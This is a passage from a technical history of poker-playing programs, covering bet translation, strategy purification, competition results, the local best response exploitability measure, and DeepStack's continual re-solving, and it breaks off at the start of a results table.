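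Soft translation chooses at random between the two neighboring sizes, with probabilities that depend on how close each is. By 2014 most top programs used a version by Ganzfried and Sandholm, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes on the menu. The program treats the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

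and as B otherwise. Suppose the opponent bets 75 into a pot of 100, and the nearest sizes are half the pot and the full pot. Then

f(0.75) = (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7

so the program responds as if to a bet of 50 about 43% of the time and as if to a bet of 100 about 57% of the time.

The formula follows from the earlier rule of calling a river bet of S times the pot with probability 1/(1 + S). That probability is 2/3 for a half-pot bet and 1/2 for a pot-sized one. Against a bet of 0.75 times the pot, the program's overall calling frequency is 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which equals 1/(1 + 0.75), as the rule requires. In general, setting f/(1 + A) + (1 − f)/(1 + B) equal to 1/(1 + x) and solving for f gives the mapping.

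Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that earlier mappings were highly exploitable and that theirs was much less so. But their mapping did only about as well as the older ones against programs from the 2012 competition.

### A wrong idea of the pot

Even when translation produces the right calling frequency, it leaves the program with a false record of the hand. If the program reads the bet of 75 as 50 and calls, it continues as though the pot were 200 when it is really 250, and later bets can widen the gap.

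Schnizlein and colleagues built an opponent that exploits this without looking at its own cards. Their game had a big blind of $2 and stacks of $1,000, and their program used the simple menu with hard translation. Hard translation sets the boundary between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet at the square root of the product of the two bet sizes. If both players have put in $2, the pot is $4 and each has $998 left.

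1. On the flop, the boundary is √(4 × 998), or about $63.20. The attacker bets $63, and the program reads it as $4. If the program calls, the real pot is $130, but the program's record shows $12.
2. On the turn, each player has $935 left, so the boundary is √(130 × 935), or about $348.60. The attacker bets $349, and the program reads it as all-in.
3. The program now looks up its reply to a bet of $994 into a pot of $12. By the river rule, which is only a rough guide on the turn, it should call such a bet about 1% of the time. The correct frequency for the real bet is about 27%.

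The attacker risks $349 to win $130, which is profitable if the program folds more than 73% of the time. Even if the program calls, the attacker hasn't risked its whole stack. Schnizlein and colleagues tested this attacker and several other opponents against two copies of the program that differed only in their translation. The table gives each opponent's winnings, converted to mbb/h.

| Opponent | Against hard translation | Against soft translation |
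|---|---|---|
| Ignores its cards and distorts the pot | 13,505 | −2,830 |
| Bets large with its best quarter of hands and small with the rest | 2,710 | 750 |
| Equilibrium of a game with bets of 75% of the pot | 5 | 35 |
| Equilibrium of a game with bets of 125% of the pot | −5 | −10 |

Soft translation beats the first attacker but still loses heavily to the second. Schnizlein and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em, a game small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly. It lowered exploitability in every case they tried but never came close to eliminating it. Schmid considers soft translation far too weak a fix for the problem.

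The pseudo-harmonic mapping has the same limitation, as Claudico's match showed. In one hand, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop, but its translated record showed about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four of the same suit. Ganzfried calculates that a call needed to win only about 25% of the time to break even, and the hand had a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. In another hand, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest size on Claudico's menu. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing three-quarters of its stack. Ganzfried reviewed the log files with Doug Polk, one of the professionals, and they agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico had recorded.

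A larger menu makes these errors smaller, but memory limits its size. To bring the real pot back in line with their record of it, some Alberta programs made a bet they would not otherwise have chosen. Ganzfried points out that this replaces one mistake with another.

### Purification

Many programs adjusted the solution of their small game before playing it. One adjustment, purification, makes a program always take its most probable action. If the solution calls 51% of the time and folds 49%, the purified program always calls. A milder version, thresholding, drops only actions whose probability falls below a cutoff and rescales the rest. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argue that small probabilities are often noise from a coarse abstraction or an unfinished computation.

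Both methods did well in competition. In 2010, Carnegie Mellon entered two versions of Tartanian4 that differed only in this last step. The purified version won the event that ranked programs by total winnings, and it beat the version with a 15% cutoff by 80 mbb/h.

Purification can nevertheless make a program far easier to exploit. In the earlier river example, a player who calls 51% of the time is exploitable for 0.005 of the pot. Purification makes that player always call, which raises the figure to 0.25. An opponent that stopped bluffing would gain the full 0.25, while one that kept playing the equilibrium strategy would gain nothing from the change.

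In limit hold'em, Ganzfried and colleagues could measure the effect on whole programs. Purification lowered the exploitability of Carnegie Mellon's GS6 from 464 to 350 mbb/h, and a 15% cutoff lowered it to 318. Purification raised Hyperborean's exploitability from 235 to 437. (Johanson and colleagues give 135.4 for the Hyperborean.IRO entry of the same year, so the two papers may have measured different versions.) Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that purification helps most when the abstraction is coarse.

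Ordinary purification always plays the most probable action, which biases it against betting when a solution spreads its bets over many sizes. If the solution folds 10% of the time, calls 25%, and divides the other 65% among four bet sizes, none of which exceeds 20%, purification selects the call. Tartanian7 used a refined version that first chose among folding, calling and betting, and then picked the most probable bet size. It also folded whenever the solution gave folding a probability above 20%. In tests against the strongest two programs of 2013, this version won an average of 71 mbb/h, compared with 37 for ordinary purification and 20 for the unmodified solution. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that all these methods can increase exploitability, but they expected opponents to find it hard to take advantage.

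Purification also saved space in Baby Tartanian8. The full solution took up 16 terabytes, but the competition allowed only 200 gigabytes. Brown and Sandholm kept the random mixing before the flop, where the strategy is tiny, and stored a single action for every later situation. Lisý and Bowling could not test the program, but they expected it to be highly exploitable for this reason.

### The 2014 and 2016 competitions

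Tartanian7 beat all 13 of its opponents in 2014, by margins from 20 ± 16 to 1,819 ± 111 mbb/h. The Computer Poker Research Group at Alberta reported no statistically significant differences between Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot, which finished behind it in the instant-runoff event.

The instant-runoff event repeatedly eliminates the program with the worst results against those still in the competition. In 2016, the organizers first placed Baby Tartanian8 third. Waugh (2016) then announced in *ACPC 2016* that, because of an error in the random seeds, the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. New matches produced a different order, which Waugh describes as statistically significant.

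| Place | Program | Result (mbb/h) | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baby Tartanian8 | – | – |
| 2 | Slumbot | −11.88 ± 10.33 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 3 | Act1 | −16.82 ± 14.35 | Average of the other two |

Gaps this small show that the three programs were closely matched, but they don't measure how far any of them was from equilibrium. The programs shared a design, and therefore its weaknesses, and none was built to attack the others. In 2010, 15 of the 17 entrants that described their methods played a fixed strategy and didn't try to exploit opponents. Their menus of bet sizes also overlapped, since nearly all included pot-sized and all-in bets, so the programs seldom severely tested how their opponents translated bets that weren't on their menus.

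Schnizlein and colleagues showed that a program can do well in such matches and still be highly exploitable. Their program with hard translation came within 5 mbb/h of breaking even against equilibrium strategies computed with other betting menus, but it lost 13,505 mbb/h to an opponent that ignored its cards. Slumbot and Act1 used far better abstractions, yet Lisý and Bowling's simple attacker still won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each, well over a hundred times the gaps in the 2016 table.

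## Local best response, 2016: the competition bots measured

Until the end of 2016, teams judged a new no-limit bot mainly by playing it against other bots. Lisý and Bowling gave them a measure that does not depend on which opponents are available. Their local best response (LBR) is an attacker that is given the tested bot's probability of taking each action with each hand. It uses these probabilities every time it acts, looking one action ahead and assuming that nobody bets after that. It treats each hand separately and can consider any list of bet sizes.

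### How LBR chooses an action

LBR tracks its opponent's range with Bayes' rule. The range gives each hand h a probability π(h), and σ(s, h, a) is the probability that the opponent takes action a with hand h in situation s (the public cards and the betting so far). After each of the opponent's actions, LBR multiplies π(h) by σ(s, h, a) for every hand and rescales the results to sum to 1. It takes σ directly from the program under test, so the range is exact.

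When LBR has to act, it first calculates w, its chance of winning if both players check or call until the showdown. To do so, it deals every possible combination of the remaining public cards and averages the results over the opponent's range. It counts folding as zero, since the chips already in the pot are gone. If the pot holds P and LBR must add k to call, then calling is worth

U(call) = wP − (1 − w)k

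Suppose the opponent bets 10 into a pot of 10 on the turn, so P is 20 and k is 10. If LBR wins 35% of the time against the opponent's range, calling is worth 0.35 × 20 − 0.65 × 10 = 0.5, so LBR ranks calling above folding.

A bet takes more work, because the opponent may fold, and the hands that don't fold are usually the better ones. For each bet size b, LBR looks up how often every hand in the range would fold and adds up the total:

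f = Σ π(h) · σ(s, h, fold)

It then multiplies each π(h) by 1 − σ(s, h, fold) and rescales, which leaves the range of hands that would continue. Its chance of winning against this new range is w′. If b is the amount that LBR puts in beyond the call, the bet is worth

U(b) = fP + (1 − f) [ w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(k + b) ]

LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

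If LBR holds a worthless hand on the river, with a pot of 10 and no bet to call, checking earns nothing. If the opponent would fold 60% of its range to a pot-sized bet, bluffing earns an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so LBR bets. The bluff would earn zero on average if the opponent folded half its range, as the rule for pot-sized bets requires. LBR repeats the calculation for every bet size on its list. If the same opponent would fold 70% of its range to a bet of 20, that bluff earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so LBR chooses the smaller bet.

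The second range matters most for middling hands. Suppose the pot is 10 and LBR's river hand beats exactly half the opponent's range, the half that would fold to a bet. Checking wins the pot half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. A bet of 10 wins the pot half the time and loses 10 the other half, so it is worth 0 on average, and LBR checks.

On the river, these values are nearly exact, and are wrong only when the opponent raises, or bets after LBR has checked. On earlier rounds, they can be badly wrong, because LBR ignores all the betting still to come. The bound still holds, because Lisý and Bowling report what LBR wins in hands that it plays to the end under the normal rules, rather than these values.

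LBR is fast enough to test slow programs. With n bet sizes, a hand takes at most about 1,326n times as long as in an ordinary match, because LBR may have to look up how the program would respond to every bet with every possible hand. The factor falls to about n + 1 for programs that solve the end of a hand during play, because they compute the strategy for all their hands at once. LBR can also test a program that translates bets at random. It estimates the program's probabilities by averaging many random draws. The program then makes a fresh draw to choose its actual move, so the estimate does not reveal that move in advance.

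### The bots and the results

Lisý and Bowling asked for access to the top three programs of 2016. Eric Jackson and Tim Reiff provided Slumbot and Act1. The test left out Baby Tartanian8 because the Carnegie Mellon team could not take part before the paper's deadline. Baby Tartanian8 won both of that year's no-limit events, according to Spice and Froelich's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*. LBR would probably have done well against it, because purification made Baby Tartanian8 so predictable after the first round that LBR could have used each action to rule out every hand the program would have played differently.

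The other two bots were the University of Alberta's Hyperborean programs of 2013 and 2014. One of Alberta's two entries won the instant-runoff event in 2013, but Lisý and Bowling don't specify which one they tested. In 2014, Tartanian7 won both events and the better Hyperborean entry finished third in the instant runoff. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), which used LBR to test a learning algorithm, describes the exploitable bots as competition-winning, which is true of at most one of the four.

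For each setting, LBR played 50,000 deals twice, once from each seat. To reduce the effect of luck further, Lisý and Bowling scored each hand by its average result over all the cards the bot could have held while betting the same way. The two techniques together narrowed the margins of error by about 20%.

The settings differ in which bets LBR may make and when it starts choosing its actions. In some, it chooses in all four rounds, while in others it always checks or calls in the first two rounds and chooses only on the turn and river. The largest set of bet sizes has 56, which are all-in and 55 multiples of the pot from 0.05 to about 95, each 15% larger than the one before. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

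| Bets LBR may make | Rounds in which it chooses | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| None (fold or call only) | Turn and river | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
| Pot, all-in | Turn and river | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
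| The bot's own sizes | Turn and river | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 sizes | Turn and river | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Each figure is a lower bound, so the highest one in a column is the most informative. Act1's highest figure, 3,302, is the smallest among the bots, and its confidence interval starts at 3,180. Lisý and Bowling therefore report with 97.5% confidence that each bot's exploitability is above 3,180 mbb/h, more than four times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand. At 3,180 mbb/h, a bot would lose its stack of 200 big blinds about every 63 hands, compared with about every 267 hands for a player who always folds.

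The bots lose much less in the first row, but still more than a player who folds whenever facing a bet. Moravčík and colleagues calculated that such a player loses 250 mbb/h to an opponent that never bets, because the player gives up the small blind in one seat and both players check until the showdown in the other.

LBR wins these amounts without ever planning beyond its next action, so an attacker that knows the bots' probabilities needs very little skill to beat them. A person without that knowledge could not expect to win as much.

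### Waiting and the cost of extra options

When LBR waited until the turn to use its 56 bet sizes, it won about eight times as much against the two Hyperborean programs, and almost five times as much against Slumbot, as when it used them from the start. Lisý and Bowling give two reasons why betting earlier wins less. LBR bets large amounts before it has learned much from the opponent's actions, and it makes the opponent fold while the pot is still small.

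The second reason follows from the way LBR values a bet. Suppose a program folds 60% of its range to pot-sized bets on every round. With a pot of 2 on the flop, bluffing with a hopeless hand earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If LBR checks and calls until the pot has grown to 10, the same bluff earns 2. LBR's calculation misses this larger gain because it assumes that a check on the flop leads to a showdown with no further betting. It therefore values checking at 0 and bets immediately to earn 0.4. Forcing LBR to delay its bets is a crude correction for looking only one step ahead.

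This is also why a longer list of bets can lower the result. An exact best response never does worse with more options, because it can ignore any that don't help. LBR, however, may pick an option that looks good now and, as Moravčík and colleagues explain, miss a chance to exploit a larger flaw later. Hyperborean 2013 lost 1,048 mbb/h when LBR could only fold or call, but 619 when LBR could also choose among 56 bet sizes in every round. With LBR waiting for the turn in both cases, Slumbot lost 257 mbb/h less to the 56 sizes than to pot-sized and all-in bets alone. The difference is larger than the margins of error can explain.

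Waiting doesn't help against every opponent. Lisý and Bowling also tried LBR on a player who chooses among the legal actions at random. When LBR could only fold or call, waiting for the turn lowered its winnings from 15.7 to 2.2 big blinds per hand, presumably because LBR had to call large early raises with bad cards. When LBR could also make pot-sized and all-in bets, waiting raised its winnings from 39.1 to 80.7. The random player can only fold or call when facing an all-in bet, so it folds half the time even with a hand that can't lose. Against a player who calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, waiting raised the winnings of the fold-or-call version from 7.1 to 16.2.

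Researchers therefore need to run several versions of LBR and keep the highest result. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* used three. One of them could fold or call in the first two rounds and could also make pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two. Unlike the waiting version above, it could fold bad hands before the turn.

Moravčík and colleagues also tried LBR on the flop. It called before the flop, chose among 56 bet sizes on the flop, and only folded or called after that. Hyperborean 2014 lost 983 ± 95 mbb/h, Slumbot 1,227 ± 79 and Act1 847 ± 78. These losses are a fifth to a third of what the same bots lost when LBR used 56 bet sizes on the turn and river, but still more than they would have lost by folding every hand, so their weaknesses were not confined to the last two rounds.

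### Act1 and Slumbot

Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the 2016 instant runoff, but its largest measured loss to LBR is 718 mbb/h higher than Act1's. Lisý and Bowling note that no match among the top three programs had a margin above 24 mbb/h. The 718 mbb/h difference between the two programs' lower bounds is about 30 times that.

Waugh describes the corrected order of finish as statistically significant, while Moravčík and colleagues describe Act1 and Slumbot as statistically indistinguishable when they play each other. Both can be right, because the order of finish depended on each program's results against all the others that remained, including Baby Tartanian8, and not only on the match between these two.

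Moravčík and colleagues also report that Act1's advantage against LBR is 1,300 mbb/h, which doesn't match their table. There, the difference is 1,423 mbb/h when LBR may bet the pot or go all in, and 461 when it has 56 bet sizes on the turn and river. The difference between each program's largest loss is 718.

None of these differences proves that Act1 is closer to equilibrium. LBR shows that Slumbot is exploitable for at least about 3,900 mbb/h and Act1 for at least 3,180, but a better attacker might win 6,000 from either. The ranking also depends on the settings. When LBR used 56 bet sizes from the first round, Act1 lost more than three times as much as Slumbot. Act1 did better in the other five settings that both programs faced, including the one on the flop. Lisý and Bowling argue that a program that does much better against LBR is likely to be closer to equilibrium, which is a reasonable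 guess.

### Card abstraction or translation?

Lisý and Bowling mostly blame the bots' losses on the grouping of hands, while Schmid blames translation. The table can help us decide between these explanations, because a bot has nothing to translate when its opponent uses only bets from the bot's own menu.

The clearest case is the version of LBR that never bets. It responds to the bot's bets only by folding or calling, so the hand stays within the small game that the bot's builders solved. The bots still lost between 390 and 1,048 mbb/h. These losses mean that the bots bet with the wrong hands, which let LBR use their ranges to choose when to call and when to fold.

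Almost every bot's menu of bet sizes includes pot-sized and all-in bets. Using only these two, LBR won about four-fifths of its best result against both Hyperborean programs and Act1, and achieved its best result against Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling knew the Hyperborean programs' full menus, so they could also test LBR using only bets from those menus. Against the 2013 version, LBR won 4,743 mbb/h this way, and allowing all 56 sizes added 319, or about 7%. Against the 2014 version, LBR won 114 less with all 56 sizes, a difference within the margin of error.

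Translation therefore can't be the main source of the losses LBR found in the Hyperborean programs. The same is probably true of Slumbot and Act1, though Lisý and Bowling did not know those programs' exact menus. If either program's menu lacked a pot-sized bet in some situations, part of that program's losses in that row would come from translation.

A bot can also lose chips without any translation because its solution is unfinished or because its builders altered it afterwards, for example by purification. Lisý and Bowling consider an unfinished solution an unlikely explanation, because recent competition bots generally came close to equilibrium within their small games. Card abstraction is therefore the most plausible main cause, though they did not test this directly by changing only how one of these bots groups hands.

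Card abstraction was much less damaging in limit hold'em, where Hyperborean 2011 had an exact exploitability of 106 mbb/h. The likely reason is that pots grow much faster in no-limit. In the earlier example of two hands in one group, the program lost an eighth of the pot by playing them alike. That is a quarter of a big blind in a pot of 2 big blinds, but 5 big blinds in a pot of 40. LBR can build a pot that large with two or three bets and then profit when the program misplays its hand.

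The table is weaker evidence of how much a bot could lose through translation against a better attacker. LBR considers one bet at a time, so it can't plan a series of bets that gradually distorts the bot's record of the pot. The card-blind attacker that Schnizlein and colleagues built did this and won far more than LBR did here, although the bot it faced had a cruder betting menu and deeper stacks. Lisý and Bowling's results show that card abstraction alone was probably enough to lose thousands of mbb/h, but they put no upper limit on how much translation might add to that loss.

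### The Full Cards control

In 2013, Johanson called for a no-limit test game in which researchers could study betting abstraction and translation separately from other errors. Ideally, a program that could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in would be highly exploitable in this game, leaving room for better methods to show an improvement. Lisý and Bowling ran a similar test on a program called Full Cards. It had the same four actions but distinguished between all hands, so card abstraction could not be a cause of its exploitability. Solving it took about 14 processor-years and almost 2 terabytes of memory, even with stacks of only 100 big blinds instead of 200.

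The table gives the winnings of several attackers against it. Except in the last row, Full Cards used hard translation.

| Attacker | Bets it may make | Rounds in which it chooses | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBR | None (fold or call only) | All | −424 ± 37 |
| LBR | None (fold or call only) | Turn and river | −819 ± 52 |
| LBR | Pot, all-in | Turn and river | −536 ± 87 |
| Exact best response | Pot, all-in | All | 90 |
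| LBR | 56 sizes | All | 1,607 ± 76 |
| LBR | 56 sizes | Turn and river | 2,403 ± 87 |
| LBR, against soft translation | 56 sizes | Turn and river | 1,981 ± 224 |

Full Cards was hard to exploit when its opponent used only the same four actions. Its builders computed an exact best response limited to those actions, and that response won only 90 mbb/h. The competition bots had lost at least 2,597 mbb/h to LBR's pot-sized and all-in bets, which supports the argument that their card groups made them exploitable. The comparison is imperfect because the competition bots played with stacks twice as deep.

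With other bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h, more than three times what folding every hand loses. It still won 1,849 mbb/h with only five sizes: the smallest legal bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

A river example shows how LBR finds these openings. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and each player has 95 left. Full Cards has responses to bets of 10 and 95. If it sets the boundary between them as Schnizlein and colleagues' program did, the boundary is √(10 × 95), or about 30.8 big blinds.

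- A bet of 30 counts as a pot-sized bet, so the program calls half the time. It should call a quarter of the time. LBR's best hands therefore earn 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 big blinds instead of 17.5.
- A bet of 31 counts as all-in, so the program calls less than 10% of the time. It should call about 24% of the time. A worthless hand therefore earns about 6.1 big blinds by bluffing instead of nothing.

LBR needs no special knowledge of translation to do this. It calculates how often the program would fold to each bet size, and the opportunity shows up in the values of the bets on either side of the boundary. Soft translation lowered LBR's winnings by less than a fifth.

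Schmid cites Full Cards as further confirmation that translation makes abstraction-based bots exploitable. It confirms this for a program with very few bet sizes and no card abstraction, but doesn't show that translation caused the competition bots' losses. Those bots had more bet sizes, and LBR could win most of what it won from them without any translation.

A program that distinguished every hand had memory for only a few bet sizes, and an opponent could exploit it by betting amounts in between. Adding bet sizes meant grouping hands, and the bots that did so lost even more. From these two sets of results, Lisý and Bowling concluded that a program close to equilibrium would require a "substantial paradigm shift".

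Full Cards also shows that LBR can lose to an exploitable program, so a failed attack proves little. An exact best response with pot-sized and all-in bets won 90 mbb/h, while LBR with the same bets lost 536. The version of LBR that waited and could only fold or call lost 819, more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

The turn decision described earlier suggests how this happens. LBR valued a call of 10 at 0.5 because it had a 35% chance of winning and assumed no more betting. Suppose the river card changes nothing, so 65% of the opponent's range still beats LBR's hand. The pot is now 30. A strong opponent bets 30 with all of those winning hands and half as many bluffs, which makes calling the river bet worth zero to LBR. The opponent therefore bets 97.5% of its range. LBR wins the pot without facing a bet in the other 2.5% of cases, which adds 0.75 on average. The turn call was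 actually worth 0.75 − 10 = −9.25.

Against a program that bets well, LBR can therefore keep playing many hands that it should have folded, and these losses can hide what it wins from the program's mistakes. The competition bots made mistakes large enough for LBR to win despite these losses. A program with smaller mistakes could beat LBR and still be exploitable for an unknown amount, as Full Cards was before LBR tried other bet sizes. This difficulty arose within months, when Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack with LBR and LBR lost in every setting.

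## DeepStack, 2017: what local best response could not find

Each time DeepStack has to act, it computes a new strategy for the real pot and the real cards in its current situation, rather than looking up an action in the solution of a smaller game. The team that built it, mostly at the University of Alberta, included Lisý and Bowling, the inventors of LBR.

### Re-solving one situation safely

The obvious way to compute a strategy mid-hand is to work out both players' equilibrium ranges and solve the rest of the hand from there. Schmid, one of DeepStack's builders, calls this unsafe re-solving. It can produce an exploitable strategy, as the earlier river example shows with DeepStack as the caller. The pot is 1, and the opponent holds either the best hand or a worthless one. At equilibrium, a third of the opponent's pot-sized bets are bluffs, so calling and folding both earn nothing. A solver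 that treats this range as fixed may therefore return any calling frequency, including always calling or always folding. Always calling would lose heavily to an opponent who bluffed less often, and always folding would lose heavily to one who bluffed more often.

Claudico re-solved its river play in this unsafe way. To measure the effect, Schmid took about 2,000 river situations from another no-limit program and re-solved each one. After unsafe re-solving, the opponent hand whose value rose most gained an average of about 519 chips, in a game with a big blind of 100.

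DeepStack instead uses a list, calculated earlier, of what the opponent could earn with each hand. In the example, the best hand earns 1.5 at equilibrium and the worthless hand earns 0. The new strategy must not let either hand earn more. If DeepStack calls a pot-sized bet with probability c, the best hand earns 1 + c by betting, so c can be at most 1/2. The worthless hand earns 1 − 2c by bluffing, so c must be at least 1/2. DeepStack must therefore call with the equilibrium probability, 1/2, which it can find without knowing how often this opponent bluffs.

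The numbers on the list are counterfactual values, which are calculated, as in CFR, as if the opponent had deliberately steered play to this point. To enforce the limits, DeepStack adds a choice at the start of the game it solves. The opponent receives a hand and can either stop and take its listed value or play on. If DeepStack's strategy gave some hand more than its listed value, the opponent would play on with it, so the solver looks for a strategy against which the opponent gains nothing by playing on with any hand. The added choice comes from an earlier algorithm, CFR-D.

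### What DeepStack stores

DeepStack repeats this procedure at every decision, a method Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving. Between decisions, it keeps only its own range and the opponent's counterfactual values, and updates them as follows.

- **At the start of a hand**, all of DeepStack's possible hands are equally likely. The opponent's values come from a solution computed from the beginning of the game.
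- **When DeepStack acts**, it re-solves the situation for every hand it could hold and draws an action from the probabilities for its actual hand. It updates its own range with Bayes' rule, stores the opponent's values after the chosen action, and discards the strategy.
- **When public cards appear**, it removes the hands that have become impossible and stores the values that its last solution gave for those cards.
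- **When the opponent acts**, it changes neither list.

The last rule works because the stored values assume that the opponent takes the best available action with each hand, so no action the opponent chooses can be worth more.

It also means DeepStack doesn't need to translate bets. Suppose the opponent in the river example bets 0.75 of the pot, a size DeepStack left out when it calculated the values of 1.5 and 0. DeepStack puts the real bet into the new game and applies the same two limits. The best hand earns 1 + 0.75c, so c can be at most 2/3. A bluff earns 1 − 1.75c, so c must be at least 4/7. Any frequency in that range is safe. The pseudo-harmonic mapping also produces 4/7 for this bet, but unlike a bot that translates, DeepStack always records the pot correctly.

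### The value network

Solving to the end of a hand is feasible only in the later rounds, so DeepStack does this only on the turn and river. On the river, it treats every possible holding separately. On the turn, it groups river holdings to save time. Before the flop and on the flop, it looks ahead only to the end of the current round, where a neural network estimates what each holding is worth.

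In poker, a hand's value depends on both players' ranges, so a program can't give a position a single value where its search stops, as a chess program can. Calling a pot-sized bet on the river with a hand that beats only bluffs earns nothing on average if a third of the bets are bluffs, but half the pot if half of them are. DeepStack's network therefore takes the pot size, the public cards and both ranges as inputs, and returns a value for every hand each player could hold. The ranges change with each iteration of CFR, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time.

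Moravčík and colleagues trained one network for situations just after the turn card and another for those just after the flop. To train the turn network, they generated ten million random turn situations and solved each with 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant, which took more than 175 core-years. To train the flop network, they solved one million flop situations, using the turn network to estimate values beyond the flop, so errors in the turn network could carry over into the flop network. Both networks receive the ranges in compressed form, with hands sorted into 1,000 groups. This resembles card abstraction, but the groups affect only the estimates at the end of the lookahead, so DeepStack can still play two hands in the same group differently.

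DeepStack looks at most four actions ahead, which reduces the game it must solve from more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. It also considers only a few bet sizes, typically half the pot, the full pot and all-in for its own next action, and fewer for later ones. The resulting game has about ten million decision points, and a single graphics card can solve it in under five seconds.

### What Theorem 1 promises

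Moravčík and colleagues prove that continual re-solving can come as close to equilibrium as desired. If the value function's error is below ε and each re-solve uses T iterations of CFR, their Theorem 1 states that

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations shrink the second term, but only a better value function can shrink the first. Schmid observed this pattern in Leduc hold'em, where exploitability is easy to compute. It fell as the number of search iterations rose, then leveled off at an amount that depended on the quality of the value function.

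The supplement gives a more detailed version, in which the errors accumulate over the hand. After d re-solves, the bound is

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

where k and j are again constants. After eight re-solves, the first error counts nine times and the second 17 times.

Neither version gives a number for DeepStack, because the paper doesn't evaluate the constants. In its proof, k for a single solve comes from multiplying the gap between the largest win and the largest loss by the number of decision points and the square root of the number of actions. With a gap of 400 big blinds, ten million decision points, four actions and 1,000 iterations, the term k/√T is about 250 million big blinds per hand, although a player can lose at most 200.

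Bounds of this kind are usually far too pessimistic. A similar formula would also give an absurdly large figure for Cepheus, whose exact exploitability is below 1 mbb/h. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) proves a related bound for a version of the method that samples the game. It notes that the bound could be much tighter for specific games, because the proof assumes that the part left to solve stays the same size, when in fact it shrinks quickly as play proceeds. Still, the theorem shows only that exploitability approaches zero as the errors do, and gives no useful limit on its size after 1,000 iterations.

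The value of ε is also unknown. The theorem requires a limit on the network's error in every situation the solver could encounter, but Moravčík and colleagues could only measure the average error over a random sample. They used the Huber loss, which squares small errors, with values expressed as fractions of the pot. On situations not used in training, the average loss was 0.026 for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. The flop network did much better on its training situations, where its loss was only 0.008. The figures for new situations may overstate the error, because a situation can have several equilibria with different values, and the network may have learned the values of a different equilibrium from the one the solver found.

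However, the losses measure how closely the network matches the solutions used to train it. Those solutions allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets, so the network could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the real game.

### Where DeepStack departs from the theorem

The proof assumes that the lookahead includes every legal action. DeepStack's lookahead includes only a short list of bets, which Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge "voids the soundness property of Theorem 1". DeepStack can still respond to a bet that the list omits, but the omission can make the stored values too low.

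Suppose that in the river example, DeepStack calculated the values of 1.5 and 0 using only pot-sized bets, and the opponent then bets twice the pot. If DeepStack calls with frequency c, the best hand earns 1 + 2c, which is within its limit of 1.5 only if c is at most 1/4. A bluff earns 1 − 3c, which is within its limit of 0 only if c is at least 1/3. No calling frequency satisfies both limits. Calling a third of the time is the right response to this bet, but the best hand then earns 1.67 instead of the 1.5 that DeepStack assumed on earlier rounds, so DeepStack may have let the opponent reach the river too cheaply.

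To see how large such errors might be, Moravčík and colleagues solved 100 random river situations with different lists of bets. They compared the values with those from a longer computation that used nine bet sizes. The table gives the absolute errors, summed over all hands.

| Bets in the lookahead | Iterations | Error (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sizes | 1,000 | 18.06 |
| Half pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 1,000 | 20.96 |
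| Pot, all-in | 1,000 | 25.51 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 1,000 | 41.42 |
| Half pot, all-in | 1,000 | 58.24 |
| Twice the pot, all-in | 1,000 | 64.79 |

Most of the error with pot-sized and all-in bets comes from stopping at 1,000 iterations, since even the full list of nine sizes has an error of 18.06 at that point. Adding a half-pot bet makes the values worse. Waugh and colleagues similarly found that a finer abstraction can give a worse strategy. DeepStack uses the list in the second row for its river decisions. These errors are in the values of single river situations and don't measure how much an opponent could win over a whole hand.

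DeepStack also takes two shortcuts that its theory doesn't cover. First, the detailed proof uses the values a best-responding opponent would get, while DeepStack stores the values the opponent gets in the solver's self-play. Moravčík and colleagues report that this usually gave less exploitable strategies in smaller games, but they have no theoretical justification for it. Second, when DeepStack acts first in a round, it speeds up the solver by giving 90% weight to its own estimate of the opponent's range. If the estimate is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

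The theorem therefore covers an idealized version of the program, and only an attack could show how exploitable the real one is.

### The LBR results

Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against DeepStack in four settings. The table compares LBR's winnings against DeepStack with its winnings against Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1 in the same settings.

| LBR's options before the turn | LBR's options on the turn and river | Winnings from the three bots (mbb/h) | Winnings from DeepStack (mbb/h) |
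|---|---|---|---|
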